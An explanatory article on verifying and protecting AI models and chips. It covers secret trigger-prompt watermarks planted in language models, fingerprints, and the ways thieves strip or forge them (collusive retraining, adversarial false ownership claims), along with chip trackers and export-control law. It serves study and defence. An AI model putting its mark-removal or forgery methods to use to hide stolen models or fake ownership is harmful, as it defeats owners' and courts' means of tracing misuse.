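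The company OPAQUE tries to prevent theft. Its Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard released in September 2026, keeps the weights encrypted until a machine has passed attestation (Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026)). OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on real Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware, though the public demonstration uses made-up evidence. OPAQUE acknowledges that an attacker with a stolen processor key could receive the weights, which is the problem TEE.fail exposed. In schemes that attest which model is running, such an attacker could report any hash he liked.

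Anthropic's FlashProve would not rely on hardware keys. The developer publishes a short cryptographic code for each model, and the company running the model proves mathematically, without revealing the weights, that an answer came from the model with that code. Anthropic has published a specification and source code for some of the components, but The AZB's *Anthropic Develops FlashProve to Verify the Identity of AI Models* reports that Anthropic has no current plans to use the system in its own services.

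## Must the marks hidden inside model weights stay secret?

A watermark or fingerprint may still identify a stolen model after the thief has deleted the signature file and altered the weights. Secrecy matters more for these marks than for a chip's signature, because a thief who can read the mark may be able to remove it.

### Planted marks and inherent fingerprints

The most familiar planted mark is a set of secret prompts with chosen answers. Before releasing her model, the owner writes some odd prompts, picks an answer to each that no ordinary model would give, and trains the model a little further until it gives those answers. For example, she might train it to answer "heron" to a string of nonsense syllables. To check a suspect service, she sends it the prompts as any customer could. If it gives most of the chosen answers, its model probably descends from hers.

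An owner can also plant a pattern in the weights themselves. She draws, say, 128 secret lists of random numbers, each as long as the layer she wants to mark. For each list, she multiplies every number by the corresponding weight and adds up the results. During training she adjusts the weights until each total is positive if the corresponding bit of her 128-bit message is 1 and negative if it is 0. In an unrelated model, each sign matches half the time, so the chance of matching the whole message is 1 in 2¹²⁸. But she needs the suspect model's weights to check this, and a thief who sells the model's answers over the internet doesn't share them.

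An inherent fingerprint needs no extra training. The owner looks for inputs to which her finished model responds unusually. With an image classifier, she might use a picture close to the boundary where the model switches from "cat" to "dog". A copy usually gives the same answer as the original, but an independently trained model often gives a different one because its boundary is in a slightly different place. Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IrisFP*, choose inputs near the point where all the boundaries meet and add several slightly altered versions of each. They test these groups of inputs on pirated copies and independent models, keep the groups that best tell the two apart, and set a threshold for each. A suspect model counts as pirated if enough groups reach their thresholds.

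*LiteGuard* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to models that aren't classifiers. It trains a small scoring program for each input and averages the scores. On five tasks, a pirated copy outscored an independent model in 80% to 98% of comparisons, compared with 60% to 85% for the best earlier general method. These results are good enough for deciding whom to investigate, but they are weak evidence that someone stole a model.

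### Each proof uses up part of the mark

Suppose the owner shows a court 20 secret prompts. The thief can then add a filter that blocks those prompts, or train his model to give ordinary answers to them, and he can pass them on to anyone else who has a stolen copy. If the owner planted 200 prompts and shows 20 at a time, she can prove her claim ten times at most. She may get fewer chances if the remaining prompts resemble the ones she has shown. For example, if all 200 are made of nonsense syllables, the thief can block every prompt of that kind.

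In *iSeal*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated thieves who work together. One learns a mark's prompt and answer from a lawsuit, and another trains his own copy of the model to forget them. For two earlier kinds of planted mark, the owner's success rate fell sharply within a few rounds of this training, while the stolen models worked as well as before.

A thief who has seen no prompts can still try to weaken a mark by retraining the model, merging it with another, compressing it, or rewording its answers before customers see them. Test results vary on how well this works. A planted mark called Instructional Fingerprinting survived in all four models that Xiong and colleagues retrained on ordinary instructions. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) reports finding it in only 52% of 48 models changed in a wider range of ways.

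Without the prompts, however, the thief can't test whether the mark is gone, so he may stop too soon or damage the model more than he needs to. If he had a working checker, he could keep altering and testing the model until the checker no longer found the mark, like the forger who experiments with a sealed scanner.

### Claiming a model one didn't make

A company can also use a mark to claim a rival's honest work. Suppose a judge accepts a claim if the suspect model gives at least 8 of 20 agreed answers, and an independent model gives each one by accident with a probability of 5%. If the accidents are independent, the probability that an innocent model fails this test is

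P = Σ C(20, *j*) × 0.05ʲ × 0.95²⁰⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = 8 to 20, ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻⁶

Here C(20, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* answers match. An honest accuser would therefore win against an innocent company about three times in a million.

A cheat who may choose his prompts after the rival has released its model can fake the evidence without relying on luck. He asks the rival's model 20 strange questions, trains his own model to give the same replies, and tells the judge that he settled on these answers long ago. A stricter judge might insist that a public rule generate all the prompts and answers from the accuser's key. The cheat can then try different keys. If he tries a million, he can expect about three successes and has a 94% chance of at least one. He then shows the judge only a key that worked.

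Raising the pass mark from 8 matches to 12 would reduce the rate of accidental passes to about 2 in 100 billion, but more stolen models would go undetected. If retraining has left a stolen model with a 60% chance of giving each agreed answer, the owner can identify it 98% of the time when the test requires 8 matches, but only 60% of the time when it requires 12.

### Committing to the prompts beforehand

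A better remedy is to make the accuser fix her prompts before the suspect model exists. She can do this without showing them to anyone, using a cryptographic commitment:

1. She writes down her name, the prompts, the agreed answers and the hash of her model, and adds a long random number.
2. She hashes the whole text and publishes the hash in a dated public log.
3. In a dispute, she gives the judge the text. He hashes it and compares the result with the log.

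She can't change the prompts later, because she would have to find another text with the same hash. Nobody can read the prompts from the hash, and the random number stops a thief from checking guesses by hashing likely prompts.

With the prompts fixed, the cheat gets one attempt, and his chance is back to 2.9 in a million. The judge still has to close two loopholes. A cheat could publish a million commitments in advance and open only the lucky one, so the log should allow one set of prompts per model, or charge enough to make a million commitments unaffordable. If an owner commits to 200 prompts so that she can reveal them in portions, the judge also has to draw each portion at random. An innocent model would match about 10 of the 200 by accident. If the owner could pick which 20 to open, she would need only 8 of those matches, which she would have about 79% of the time.

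### Prompts that fool every model

The calculation also assumes that an innocent model's accidental matches are rare and independent, but a dishonest claimant can choose prompts for which such matches are common. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this for image classifiers, even when the judge demands a dated commitment.

The attack uses adversarial examples, which are pictures with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier give a wrong answer. A picture made to fool the cheat's own model often transfers, meaning that it also fools models he has never seen. He commits to a set of transferable pictures and their wrong answers. When a rival later releases a classifier for the same task, it makes many of the same mistakes, and the judge takes them for a mark. If an innocent model gives each agreed answer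 60% of the time, it has a 98% chance of matching at least 8 of the 20 answers and being judged stolen, the same as the stolen model had.

Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 schemes and attacked several well-known ones, including some that use planted marks and some that use inherent fingerprints. In realistic settings, their false ownership claims succeeded against every scheme they tried. One of these claims was on the model behind Amazon's Rekognition service. They left out schemes that plant patterns directly in the weights, which earlier work had shown to be easy to defeat.

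The judge's choice of threshold also matters. Setting it just above the best score among independent models he has trained makes false claims easy, while setting it at the lowest score among stolen copies he has made lets a thief escape by disturbing his copy only slightly more. Liu and colleagues consider an average of the two groups the most sensible choice in practice.

Later researchers tried to stop accusers from choosing their own evidence. *FIT-Print* (2025) repeated the attack on three fingerprinting methods and found that innocent models looked about as close to the accuser's model as real copies did. It proposes targeted fingerprints, which require the suspect model's outputs to produce a particular signature, not just resemble the accuser's model. Chain & Hash, a 2024 method for language models, uses a hash of the whole set to select the answer to each prompt, so the owner can't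 choose convenient prompt-answer pairs. The judge can also test the prompts on unrelated models himself before accepting the 5% figure.

### A key outside the model

Xiong and colleagues designed iSeal to counter both kinds of cheating. A registration authority draws a random 128-bit key and uses it to build an encoder, a small program that turns a sentence into gibberish. The owner receives the encoder and trains her model to turn the gibberish back into the sentence. In a dispute, the judge encodes a sentence from the authority's list, sends the gibberish to the suspect service, and compares the reply with the original. He uses a different sentence each time. An error-correcting code lets him recognise the reply even if the thief has changed some of the words.

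The thief has the model but not the encoder, so he can't list the remaining test prompts. An accuser can't search for prompts that happen to trigger a match, because the authority chooses the key and the sentences. Xiong and colleagues tested iSeal on 12 language models and more than ten attacks, and the judge recognised the marked model every time. Random gibberish, a random wrong key and a key that was almost right never triggered the mark. Marking a model with 13 billion weights took five minutes on one A100 GPU. However, marking lowered one model's score on a standard set of language tasks from 59% to 56% and another's from 64% to 55%.

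The encoder is probably the weak part. The mathematical argument that a few tests reveal nothing about it assumes that it is linear, meaning it only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, and the experiments use a two-layer linear encoder. The check-digit forger solved a linear rule by subtraction. In every test, the thief's server receives the gibberish and produces the reply, so a patient thief might collect enough pairs to work out the encoder. The designers can't simply substitute a strong cipher, because the model has to learn to reverse it. When they tried AES, the models recognised at most 2% of the test prompts after the same amount of training.

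### A long key can still be easy to guess

Another study, *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), measured how many guesses a forger needs when he knows everything except the key. The watermark is for models that control robots, which start each short series of movements from random noise. The owner generates some of this noise with a secret key, and the keyed noise has the same statistics as ordinary noise. To check a suspect robot, she records its movements, calculates which noise would have produced them, and scores how well that noise fits her key.

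The right key scored about 39 on average over 16 recorded runs. The researchers tried 1,024 wrong keys and set the pass mark at 11.8, where one wrong key in a thousand passed. A forger who tries random keys therefore needs about 1,000 guesses, even though the key has 128 bits. The test with 8 of 20 prompts would take about 350,000 guesses.

The owner can raise the pass mark, since the right key scores much higher. A forger would need about a million guesses to reach a mark of 18.3 and about a billion to reach 23.1. These estimates come from a bell curve fitted to the measured scores, and the researchers warn that they aren't a cryptographic proof. A computer that already has the recordings can easily make even a billion guesses, so the owner should commit to her key in advance, just as she would to a set of prompts.

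This mark is in the noise rather than the weights. It suits a company that supplies a sealed service and fears that a partner will resell it, but a thief who obtains the weights can avoid the mark by running them with his own noise. When the researchers trained a new model to imitate a marked one, their test for the mark did no better than chance on the new model.

### Signatures that a model produces anyway

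Some marks are a by-product of how language models work. Before a model scores the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next, it scales an internal list of *d* numbers to a fixed length. These lists all lie on a sphere, which the model's last layer stretches and turns into an ellipse in *d* dimensions. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, point out that each model has its own ellipse. Somebody who has the last layer's weights can check whether the probabilities from a single step of an answer lie on that model's ellipse. In tests with four open models, each model's outputs were always closest to its own ellipse, by several orders of magnitude.

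To fake an output, a forger has to find the ellipse, which again means solving for unknown weights from samples. An ellipse in a plane has five unknowns, and one in *d* dimensions has *d*(*d* + 3)/2. With *d* = 4,096, a typical size for a small modern model, that is 8,394,752 unknowns, and the forger needs at least as many samples. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, the samples would cost about $1,000 for its smallest model, $150,699 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and over $16 million for a 70-billion-weight model priced like GPT-4 Turbo. The forger must then fit the ellipse to them, and the work grows with the sixth power of *d*, so doubling *d* multiplies it by 64. For the largest of these models, the fitting would take thousands of years on 64 processors. The researchers extrapolated that estimate from ellipses with at most 256 dimensions, and they advise readers not to take it too literally.

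This is much weaker than ordinary cryptography, where one more bit in the key doubles the forger's work. As with a message authentication code, anyone who can use the ellipse to check an output can also use it to fake one. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the law could require developers to deposit their ellipses with a trusted third party, which would settle disputes over whether a model produced a harmful answer. A forger could still save genuine outputs and splice them into a new text. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can get the ellipse from them.

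A follow-up paper, *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026), makes forgery harder by using only the order in which a model ranks the possible tokens. A model can't produce every order. A toy last layer with seven tokens and three internal numbers can produce 352 of the 5,040 possible orders, and for real models the share is extremely small. Checking by computer whether a given last layer could have produced a given order took two or three minutes for a model with 8 billion weights.

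The researchers prove that building another last layer with the same set of possible orders is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case. The proof doesn't guarantee that typical cases are hard, but in a small experiment, their attempts to imitate a last layer usually failed beyond 50 observed rankings, and the few successful imitations matched none of 2,000 new ones. The proof also doesn't cover faking a single ranking, and whether a forger can do that is an open question.

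When somebody posts weights online and says they leaked from a company, anyone can check the claim by collecting a few rankings from the company's service, if it provides them, and testing whether the posted last layer could have produced them. But neither signature can trace an altered copy. One training step that changed no weight by more than 0.000122 made every tested ranking impossible.

### A fingerprint made from refusals

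Xu and Sheng's fingerprint survives much larger changes. Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, and this training leaves a characteristic direction in a model's internal activity. To find it, Xu and Sheng run the model on harmful and harmless prompts, average the activity for each group, and subtract one average from the other. They combine the results from the middle layers into one vector, then score the similarity of two models by the angle between their vectors, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

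They tested 76 models that other people had made from six base models by compression, retraining, merging or adding adapters, and matched every one to the right family. Compressed versions typically scored above 0.96 and merged ones around 0.7, while independently trained models scored below 0.1. Two versions modified to remove refusals still scored about 0.5. Heavy pruning, which deletes many weights, reduced the score to about 0.3.

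The test needs the suspect's weights, so it can't expose a thief who only sells answers. Xu and Sheng outline three ways to let outsiders compare models without seeing the weights, none of which they have built:

- The owner publishes a short code computed from her vector, with a zero-knowledge proof that she computed it correctly from her weights.
- She publishes the code without a proof. Each of its 512 bits records on which side of a random plane the vector lies, so similar vectors get similar codes. Two models with a similarity of 0.9 should differ in about 74 bits, and unrelated ones in about 256. This is cheap, but a cheat may be able to construct a model whose code matches someone else's.
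- She deposits the vector with a trusted third party, which compares it with the suspect's in private.

All three need the suspect's cooperation or a court order, because someone has to compute the vector for the suspect's model too. Even a perfect match shows only that two models are related, not which came first. Anyone who can extract an inherent fingerprint can therefore claim the model, which is why Xiong and colleagues call such fingerprints forgeable. A dated commitment to the original weights would show which model came first.

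### Proving a mark without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the version Xu and Sheng describe, a setup program turns the calculation into a long list of simple arithmetic steps and produces two keys. The owner uses the proving key to show that she carried out every step correctly on her secret data, and anyone can check the short proof with the verification key. An owner of secret prompts could use such a proof to show that her prompts match an old commitment and that the suspect's replies include at least 8 agreed answers.

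She still has to send the prompts to the suspect service, so the thief's server receives them even if the public never sees them. They stay secret only if the thief can't tell them apart from his customers' ordinary questions. People also need a reason to believe the replies came from the suspect, such as a court officer having been present when they arrived.

A public-key mark lets a model's owner use a new prompt for every test, but a single public proof can make the mark useless. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues described how to hide a check for digital signatures inside a model, so that it responds unusually only to inputs with a valid signature. To test a suspect model, a judge could pick a random text, the owner would sign it with her private key, and a model carrying her mark would give an unusual answer, such as "heron". A thief who has seen a thousand signed prompts can't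 make another. But once she publishes the key for checking her signatures so that the public can verify the proof, the thief can put the same check in front of his model and block every signed prompt. The method also hides the check only from people who can only query the model, and a thief can inspect the weights.

| Way to prove the mark | Who learns the secret | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Show the prompts in court | Everybody | The thief can block them |
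| Trusted third party | The third party | It may leak the key or help a false accuser |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody | It is slow for large models, and the thief's server still receives the prompts |
| Public-key design | Nobody | The thief can use the public key to recognise the tests |

For now, a trusted third party is the most practical choice, and iSeal depends on one. A chipmaker can do without one because it doesn't matter if a forger can also check the tags. But if a mark can be removed, a thief can use public checking to help remove it.

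### A key or the method?

In all the planted marks described here, the secret can be a key, whether that is the prompts, the random lists, the encoder's key or the seed for the noise. Xiong and colleagues published iSeal's code, and the robot researchers published theirs. The robot researchers also gave an attacker the weights and the checking program and let him retrain the model to lower the owner's score. In all four combinations of model and robot, they could still detect the mark unless the attacker ruined the robot's performance, but in one they could no longer reliably tell whose key it was.

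They also tested a cruder mark, a faint rhythm in the robot's movements at a secret frequency. An attacker who knew nothing about the mark could find the frequency by analysing the movements and then filter it out, so keeping the design secret wouldn't have protected the mark for long.

The strongest argument for keeping a method secret applies to fingerprints that have no key, such as the refusal vector. An owner who invented such a fingerprint and told nobody could catch thieves who didn't know what to disguise. Xu and Sheng admit that somebody who knows how the refusal vector works might train a model specifically to change it, which they haven't tested. Keeping secret the harmful and harmless prompts used to compute it would probably add little, because any 500 or so give nearly the same result.

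A model's owner would have trouble proving theft with a secret marking method. A judge who doesn't know the method can't work out how often it produces false matches with innocent companies' models, or rule out that she designed it after seeing the suspect's model. If she explains it in court, later thieves can learn it too. She can use a secret method to decide whom to investigate, but to prove her case she needs a published method with a secret key.

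If the key leaks, the owner can't replace it as an army would, because she can't change the mark in a copy that somebody has already stolen. She can prepare for this by planting several marks with separate keys, committing to all of them before release, and using one key at a time.

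## When do hidden features help, and who must be able to check an AI chip?

Central banks put features that anyone can check and features that only they can check on the same banknote. The European Central Bank devised a scale of four levels for them. According to Reconnaissance's *Level 1, 2, 3 and 4 security features*, a trade glossary, the rest of the banknote industry has adopted it:

| Level | Who checks it | How |
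|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | By looking at the note |
| 2 | Shops, cashiers and payment machines | With a tool such as an ultraviolet lamp, or a sensor |
| 3 | Central banks | With sensors in the fast sorting machines at cash centres |
| 4 | Laboratories | By forensic examination |

Level 3 features are generally rare chemicals that only those sensors can identify. Giesecke+Devrient, a German banknote maker, says only central banks can check these features.

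Suppose a forger copies the watermark, the security thread and the ultraviolet ink well enough to fool shops. His notes circulate until a bank sends them to a cash centre, where the sensor detects that the rare chemical is missing. If each note reaches a cash centre every six months on average, at random times, about 86% of the fakes will pass through a sorting machine within a year. The central bank then learns that somebody has copied the public features, so it can warn shops and plan a new design, although this doesn't help a shopkeeper who has already accepted a fake.

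The forger can't experiment with this check as he could with a scanner sold to resellers. The sorting machines are in guarded buildings, few people know what they measure, and he never finds out which of his notes failed or why. The central bank can also change the chemical when it redesigns a note. The public never knew about the old chemical, so it has nothing new to learn, and the machines only have to accept both chemicals until the old notes wear out.

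A hidden feature's existence doesn't have to be secret. Giesecke+Devrient's *Unparalleled security* advertises one called the M-Feature. A forger who reads the page knows that a note may contain something he can't see, but he still has to identify and obtain the chemical. The chemical therefore works like a key that all the sorting machines share. If the secret leaks, shops are no worse off, because they never relied on it. Currency News, a trade newsletter, adds that a central bank that faces little risk of sophisticated forgery may decide it doesn't need level 3.

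### Trackers in server shipments

US investigators have secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of AI chips that they thought smugglers might divert, according to The Citizen's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, a Reuters story from August 2025. One 2024 shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers. Investigators sometimes get a judge's warrant first, which makes it easier to use the results in court.

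US customs officers put a tracker in a crate of Hughes Aircraft equipment in 1985. Using trackers on chips is relatively new, according to Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025). Reuters couldn't establish how often investigators had done this, and its story doesn't include the cost or the number of diversions the trackers exposed.

Smugglers knew about the trackers before the public did. Two resellers in China told Reuters that they regularly searched diverted servers for trackers. In a criminal case from the same month, an affidavit quotes one alleged conspirator telling another to look carefully for a tracker on servers with H200 chips.

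However, a smuggler who knows the method still doesn't know which boxes contain trackers. Suppose investigators put trackers in 2% of shipments. A smuggler who diverts 50 shipments without searching them has a 64% chance of taking at least one tracker with him. If he searches every shipment and finds four out of five trackers, the chance that he misses at least one falls to 18%. Publicity makes the trackers less effective, but they still catch careless smugglers and slow down anyone who searches for them.

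Secrecy suits trackers because only investigators have to read them. Buyers can't use them to check what they have bought. Like the labels on the dummy servers, a tracker stays with whatever it is attached to, so if the smuggler moves the GPUs into other machines, a tracker in the old box won't show where they went.

### Plant DNA on military chips

The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys most of the US military's electronic components, chose a hidden mark on the component itself. Scientific American's *Shorted Circuits* explains that Applied DNA Sciences makes the marks by isolating plant DNA, breaking it into segments and shuffling them. Each supplier gets its own mark, which it mixes into the ink on the chip or applies invisibly. To check a chip, someone swabs it and a laboratory tests whether the DNA matches.

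From November 2012, the Defense Logistics Agency required this mark on the microcircuits it bought. Its *Frequently Asked Questions for DNA Marking* (2014) reports that a research organisation tried and failed to defeat the mark by chemical and mechanical means, and that the laboratory authenticated every swab from a trial. These results show that genuine marks are durable and readable, though they come from the agency that had chosen the system. The agency gives no figure for how many fakes the marks exposed.

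The agency announced the requirement publicly, so counterfeiters knew the marks existed. Only the DNA sequences were secret, which again makes them more like keys than a hidden method.

The system was expensive for small firms. *Distributors No Longer Responsible for DNA Marking of Electronic Components* (2014), by the distributor AERI, puts the cost of getting started at more than $50,000 for each distributor. For a firm that sold the agency 1,000 chips in the first year, that is more than $50 a chip, which is a lot for an ordinary microcircuit but very little for a data-centre GPU. The agency reimbursed distributors at first, then took over the marking. *DNA marking technology improves quality through fraud prevention* (Jones, 2016) reports that by September 2016 the agency's laboratory had marked more than 120,000 microcircuits, and more than 700,000 marked ones were in circulation.

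A distributor's mark proves who sold the chip to the agency, but the seller may not be the manufacturer. If a counterfeiter fooled the distributor, the distributor would have put a genuine mark on a fake. The risk was greatest with one group of approved suppliers, who tested parts themselves and didn't need a complete paper trail back to the manufacturer. But investigators could at least have used the mark to identify which supplier to question.

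Other buyers couldn't use the marks easily. In Hammond's *Department of Defense Makes DNA Marking of Microcircuits Mandatory*, AERI's president argues that a broker would never get the proprietary DNA code from the manufacturer or have the equipment to verify it. His company had a commercial interest, but the objection is sound. Brokers particularly need a way to spot fakes because they handle parts that have passed through several hands.

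In a later request to industry, the Defense Logistics Agency says it began using plant DNA in 2015, soon after taking over the marking, and asks for new or alternative technologies that are at least as good. It doesn't say whether anyone has defeated the marks.

### The more people check, the less a secret helps

The Defense Logistics Agency could keep the sequences to a small circle because it was buying chips for the military and could test them itself. An AI chip has to satisfy many more people:

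| Who checks | What they want to know | What a secret test means for them |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Whether a returned chip is its own | No difficulty, since it designed the test |
| Investigator | Whether smugglers diverted a shipment | Useful while few people know about it |
| Buyer | Whether the chip is the model he paid for | He has to take somebody else's word |
| Customs officer | Whether the chip matches its papers | Every port needs the secret or has to wait for an answer |
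| Export authority | Whether the chip is still where it should be | It can't show the owner why a chip failed |
| Rival state | Whether the chip is genuine and hides nothing | It has reason to treat the test as a threat |

Suppose each organisation that knows a secret test has a 1% chance of leaking it in any year, independently of the others. If five organisations know it, the test has a 95% chance of staying secret for one year and a 78% chance for five years. If two hundred customs posts and resellers know it, those chances fall to 13% and about 1 in 23,000. Real organisations aren't equally careful, and a smuggler would bribe the weakest, so these figures probably overstate the chance that the test stays secret.

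A maker could keep the secret by doing all the testing itself. This works when an investigator can send a suspicious chip to a laboratory, but it works badly for a customs officer who has to decide that afternoon whether to release a container. An owner who loses an export licence over a failed test will want to see the evidence, and so will a court. Once investigators explain a hidden feature in public, they have to assume that counterfeiters know it too.

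### China's questions about back doors

A rival state worries about hidden functions in chips as well as counterfeits. In July 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to a meeting about possible "backdoors" that would allow remote access to or control over the H20, a GPU that Nvidia had designed to comply with US limits on sales to China. The regulator also cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia strongly denied having any backdoors, as The Citizen reports.

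Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer answer that August. He wrote that Nvidia's GPUs have no back doors or kill switches and shouldn't have any, because hackers could find and use them. He rejected the comparison with software that lets people locate a lost phone, since the phone's owner knows about it and controls it. Nvidia accepts monitoring software provided the user knows about it and consents.

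Reber's main historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 for encrypting phone calls. It used the NSA's secret Skipjack cipher, and officials kept a copy of each chip's key so that they could listen in. Every call had to begin with a data field that identified the key, and the receiving chip refused to decrypt the call unless the field passed a check. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found that the check was only 16 bits long, so he could forge a field without knowing the secret design. He could send random fields to a chip until it accepted one, which took about 65,000 tries and less than an hour. The call then went through, but the forged field was useless to anybody trying to listen in.

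China's regulator has no easy way to confirm Nvidia's denial, because most of the firmware inside the GPU is closed. A secret provenance feature would make the denial even harder to believe. If Chinese engineers found an undocumented circuit that responded to certain signals, they couldn't tell whether it was a harmless anti-counterfeiting test or a back door, and Nvidia would have to reveal the test to prove it was harmless. A published test avoids this problem because an inspector can see what the chip sends and when.

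Publishing the code wouldn't end the dispute, though, because a government that objects to the tracking itself will still object when it can read the code. Beijing has repeatedly denounced the chip bills in Congress as an attempt to turn trade into a weapon, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

### Checks that rivals could share

Arms-control engineers have faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons, where each side wants to count the other's missiles but trusts none of the other's equipment. In the late 1980s, Sandia National Laboratories in the United States developed a tag for this. An inspector paints a patch of clear resin containing tiny reflective crystals onto the missile and photographs it under lamps at several angles. At the next visit, she takes the same photographs again and compares the two sets. Both countries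 can know the whole method and keep copies of the pictures, because nobody can practically make a second patch with thousands of crystals at the right angles. Peeling the patch off changes the pattern.

Such a patch could identify a server or a GPU module. It has no key to steal and needs no connection to the maker. But an inspector has to visit for each check, and the patch can't show what is happening inside the chip.

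For electronic testers, each side can let the other choose at random. Suppose one country supplies ten identical testers, and the other country picks one to use and takes the other nine home to dismantle. If the supplier has tampered with one tester, the inspectors have only a one in ten chance of picking it to use. If it has tampered with more, they will certainly find at least one at home. Inspectors could also open a random sample of chips to look for hidden circuits. They would need the published design to compare with what they see, and comparing billions of transistors is slow, specialised work.

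In 2025, James Petrie and colleagues proposed a design for AI chips along these lines, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A separate security processor would monitor the accelerator inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, and the whole design would be open source so that several countries could audit it. Rivals would still have to agree on who manufactures the processor.

Nvidia's attestation already does part of this job, since a Chinese inspector could run the public check herself. But she can't check whether the US government has made Nvidia certify additional keys for the government's own use. Two governments could reduce that risk by recording each chip's public certificate together at delivery and accepting only the chips on that list, so that neither could add a certificate later without the other noticing.

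### What the Chip Security Act would require

The original text of the bill, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every chip it covered. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The wording that the bill's main House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, put forward for the annual defence bill in June is looser. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, allows a year and lets Commerce choose among several methods:

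- Inspectors visit the approved site from time to time and count the chips.
- A US company that keeps continuous control of the chips, or another company that Commerce considers reliable, confirms that they are all accounted for. The amendment calls this an attestation, but it is a company's statement and needs no signature from a chip.
- A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends a signal to the chip and measures how long the answer takes.
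- Commerce can approve other methods that show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The landmark method can be entirely public. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore receives a signed answer after 12 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres each way. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 38 milliseconds by fibre, or 25 by a perfect radio link. Signing time spoils such a test for an inspector standing beside a server, but it matters much less for determining which country the GPU is in.

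A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but forwarding the challenge to a real GPU in China would take too long for the GPU to seem nearby. To fake a nearby location, he would have to extract the GPU's key and use it on a computer near the landmark, and hiding the timing rule wouldn't prevent that.

Huizenga's amendment doesn't require Commerce to publish the checking method or to keep it secret. It does require public consultation before the final rule, which would be difficult if the public couldn't know what it was commenting on. Commerce must send Congress an unclassified report on the methods it plans to use, and may add a classified annex. In later reports, it must also estimate what it would cost to defeat stronger methods on a large scale. A buyer would want to read that estimate, but Commerce could put it in the classified annex.

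The amendment gives more protection to information about particular chips. Commerce may record each exported chip's location and user, and the amendment applies a confidentiality clause from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That clause protects material such as licence applications and evidence from investigations, unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. The department could therefore publish the test and keep the customer records confidential, much as a medicines register does.

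The bill's final text may differ. Eastland reported in Business Standard that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed, had agreed on 3 December 2026 to include it in the defence package. Her sources said the negotiators had made minimal changes. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the package, although it has passed one every year for half a century.

### The dispute over the bill

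The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, replied that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they had never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm his account. Its decision at the end of November to require Fleet Intelligence from foreign neoclouds is better evidence that some form of location checking is practical, though it doesn't prove that the check would withstand an owner determined to cheat.

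Cost seems to be a weaker objection. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, assessed the options. Infobae reports that the landmark method came out cheapest and describes it as the hardest to evade.

Critics also fear that location checks would make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the resulting flaws could spread to the systems that the chips power, including those of US allies. The danger depends on what the new function can do, since one that only signs a random number gives an attacker less to exploit than one that accepts remote commands. Huizenga's amendment says it doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch, physical changes to the hardware, or anything that would meaningfully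 undermine a chip's cybersecurity. But this wording doesn't forbid such measures, and outsiders could judge the risk only if they could examine the function.

Nvidia has also called known diversions insignificant. In an October statement quoted by Infobae, it described them as "a drop in the ocean" beside the computing capacity that China already has. John Moolenaar, another sponsor, considers smuggling a major threat to national security. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that he pointed to the charges against the three men in the Supermicro case. If the allegations are true, that case alone involves at least $510 million worth of servers, which is hard to call insignificant, whatever their share of China's computing capacity.

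Others think the bill is too weak. In a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal experience, objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be random or unannounced. An owner who knows the date can bring chips back for the day or prepare dummies. Keeping the date secret would help prevent this, and it is easy to do because the secret only has to last until the inspectors arrive. Rehman also wants Commerce's record of chips to be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty.

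Even a perfect location check would not stop a smuggled chip from running. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting. The chip itself would then do the checking while held by the person with the most reason to cheat. The licences would need digital signatures, since a secret key shared by every GPU would be as exposed as the one in AMD's processors. Even with signatures, that person could try to disable the check.
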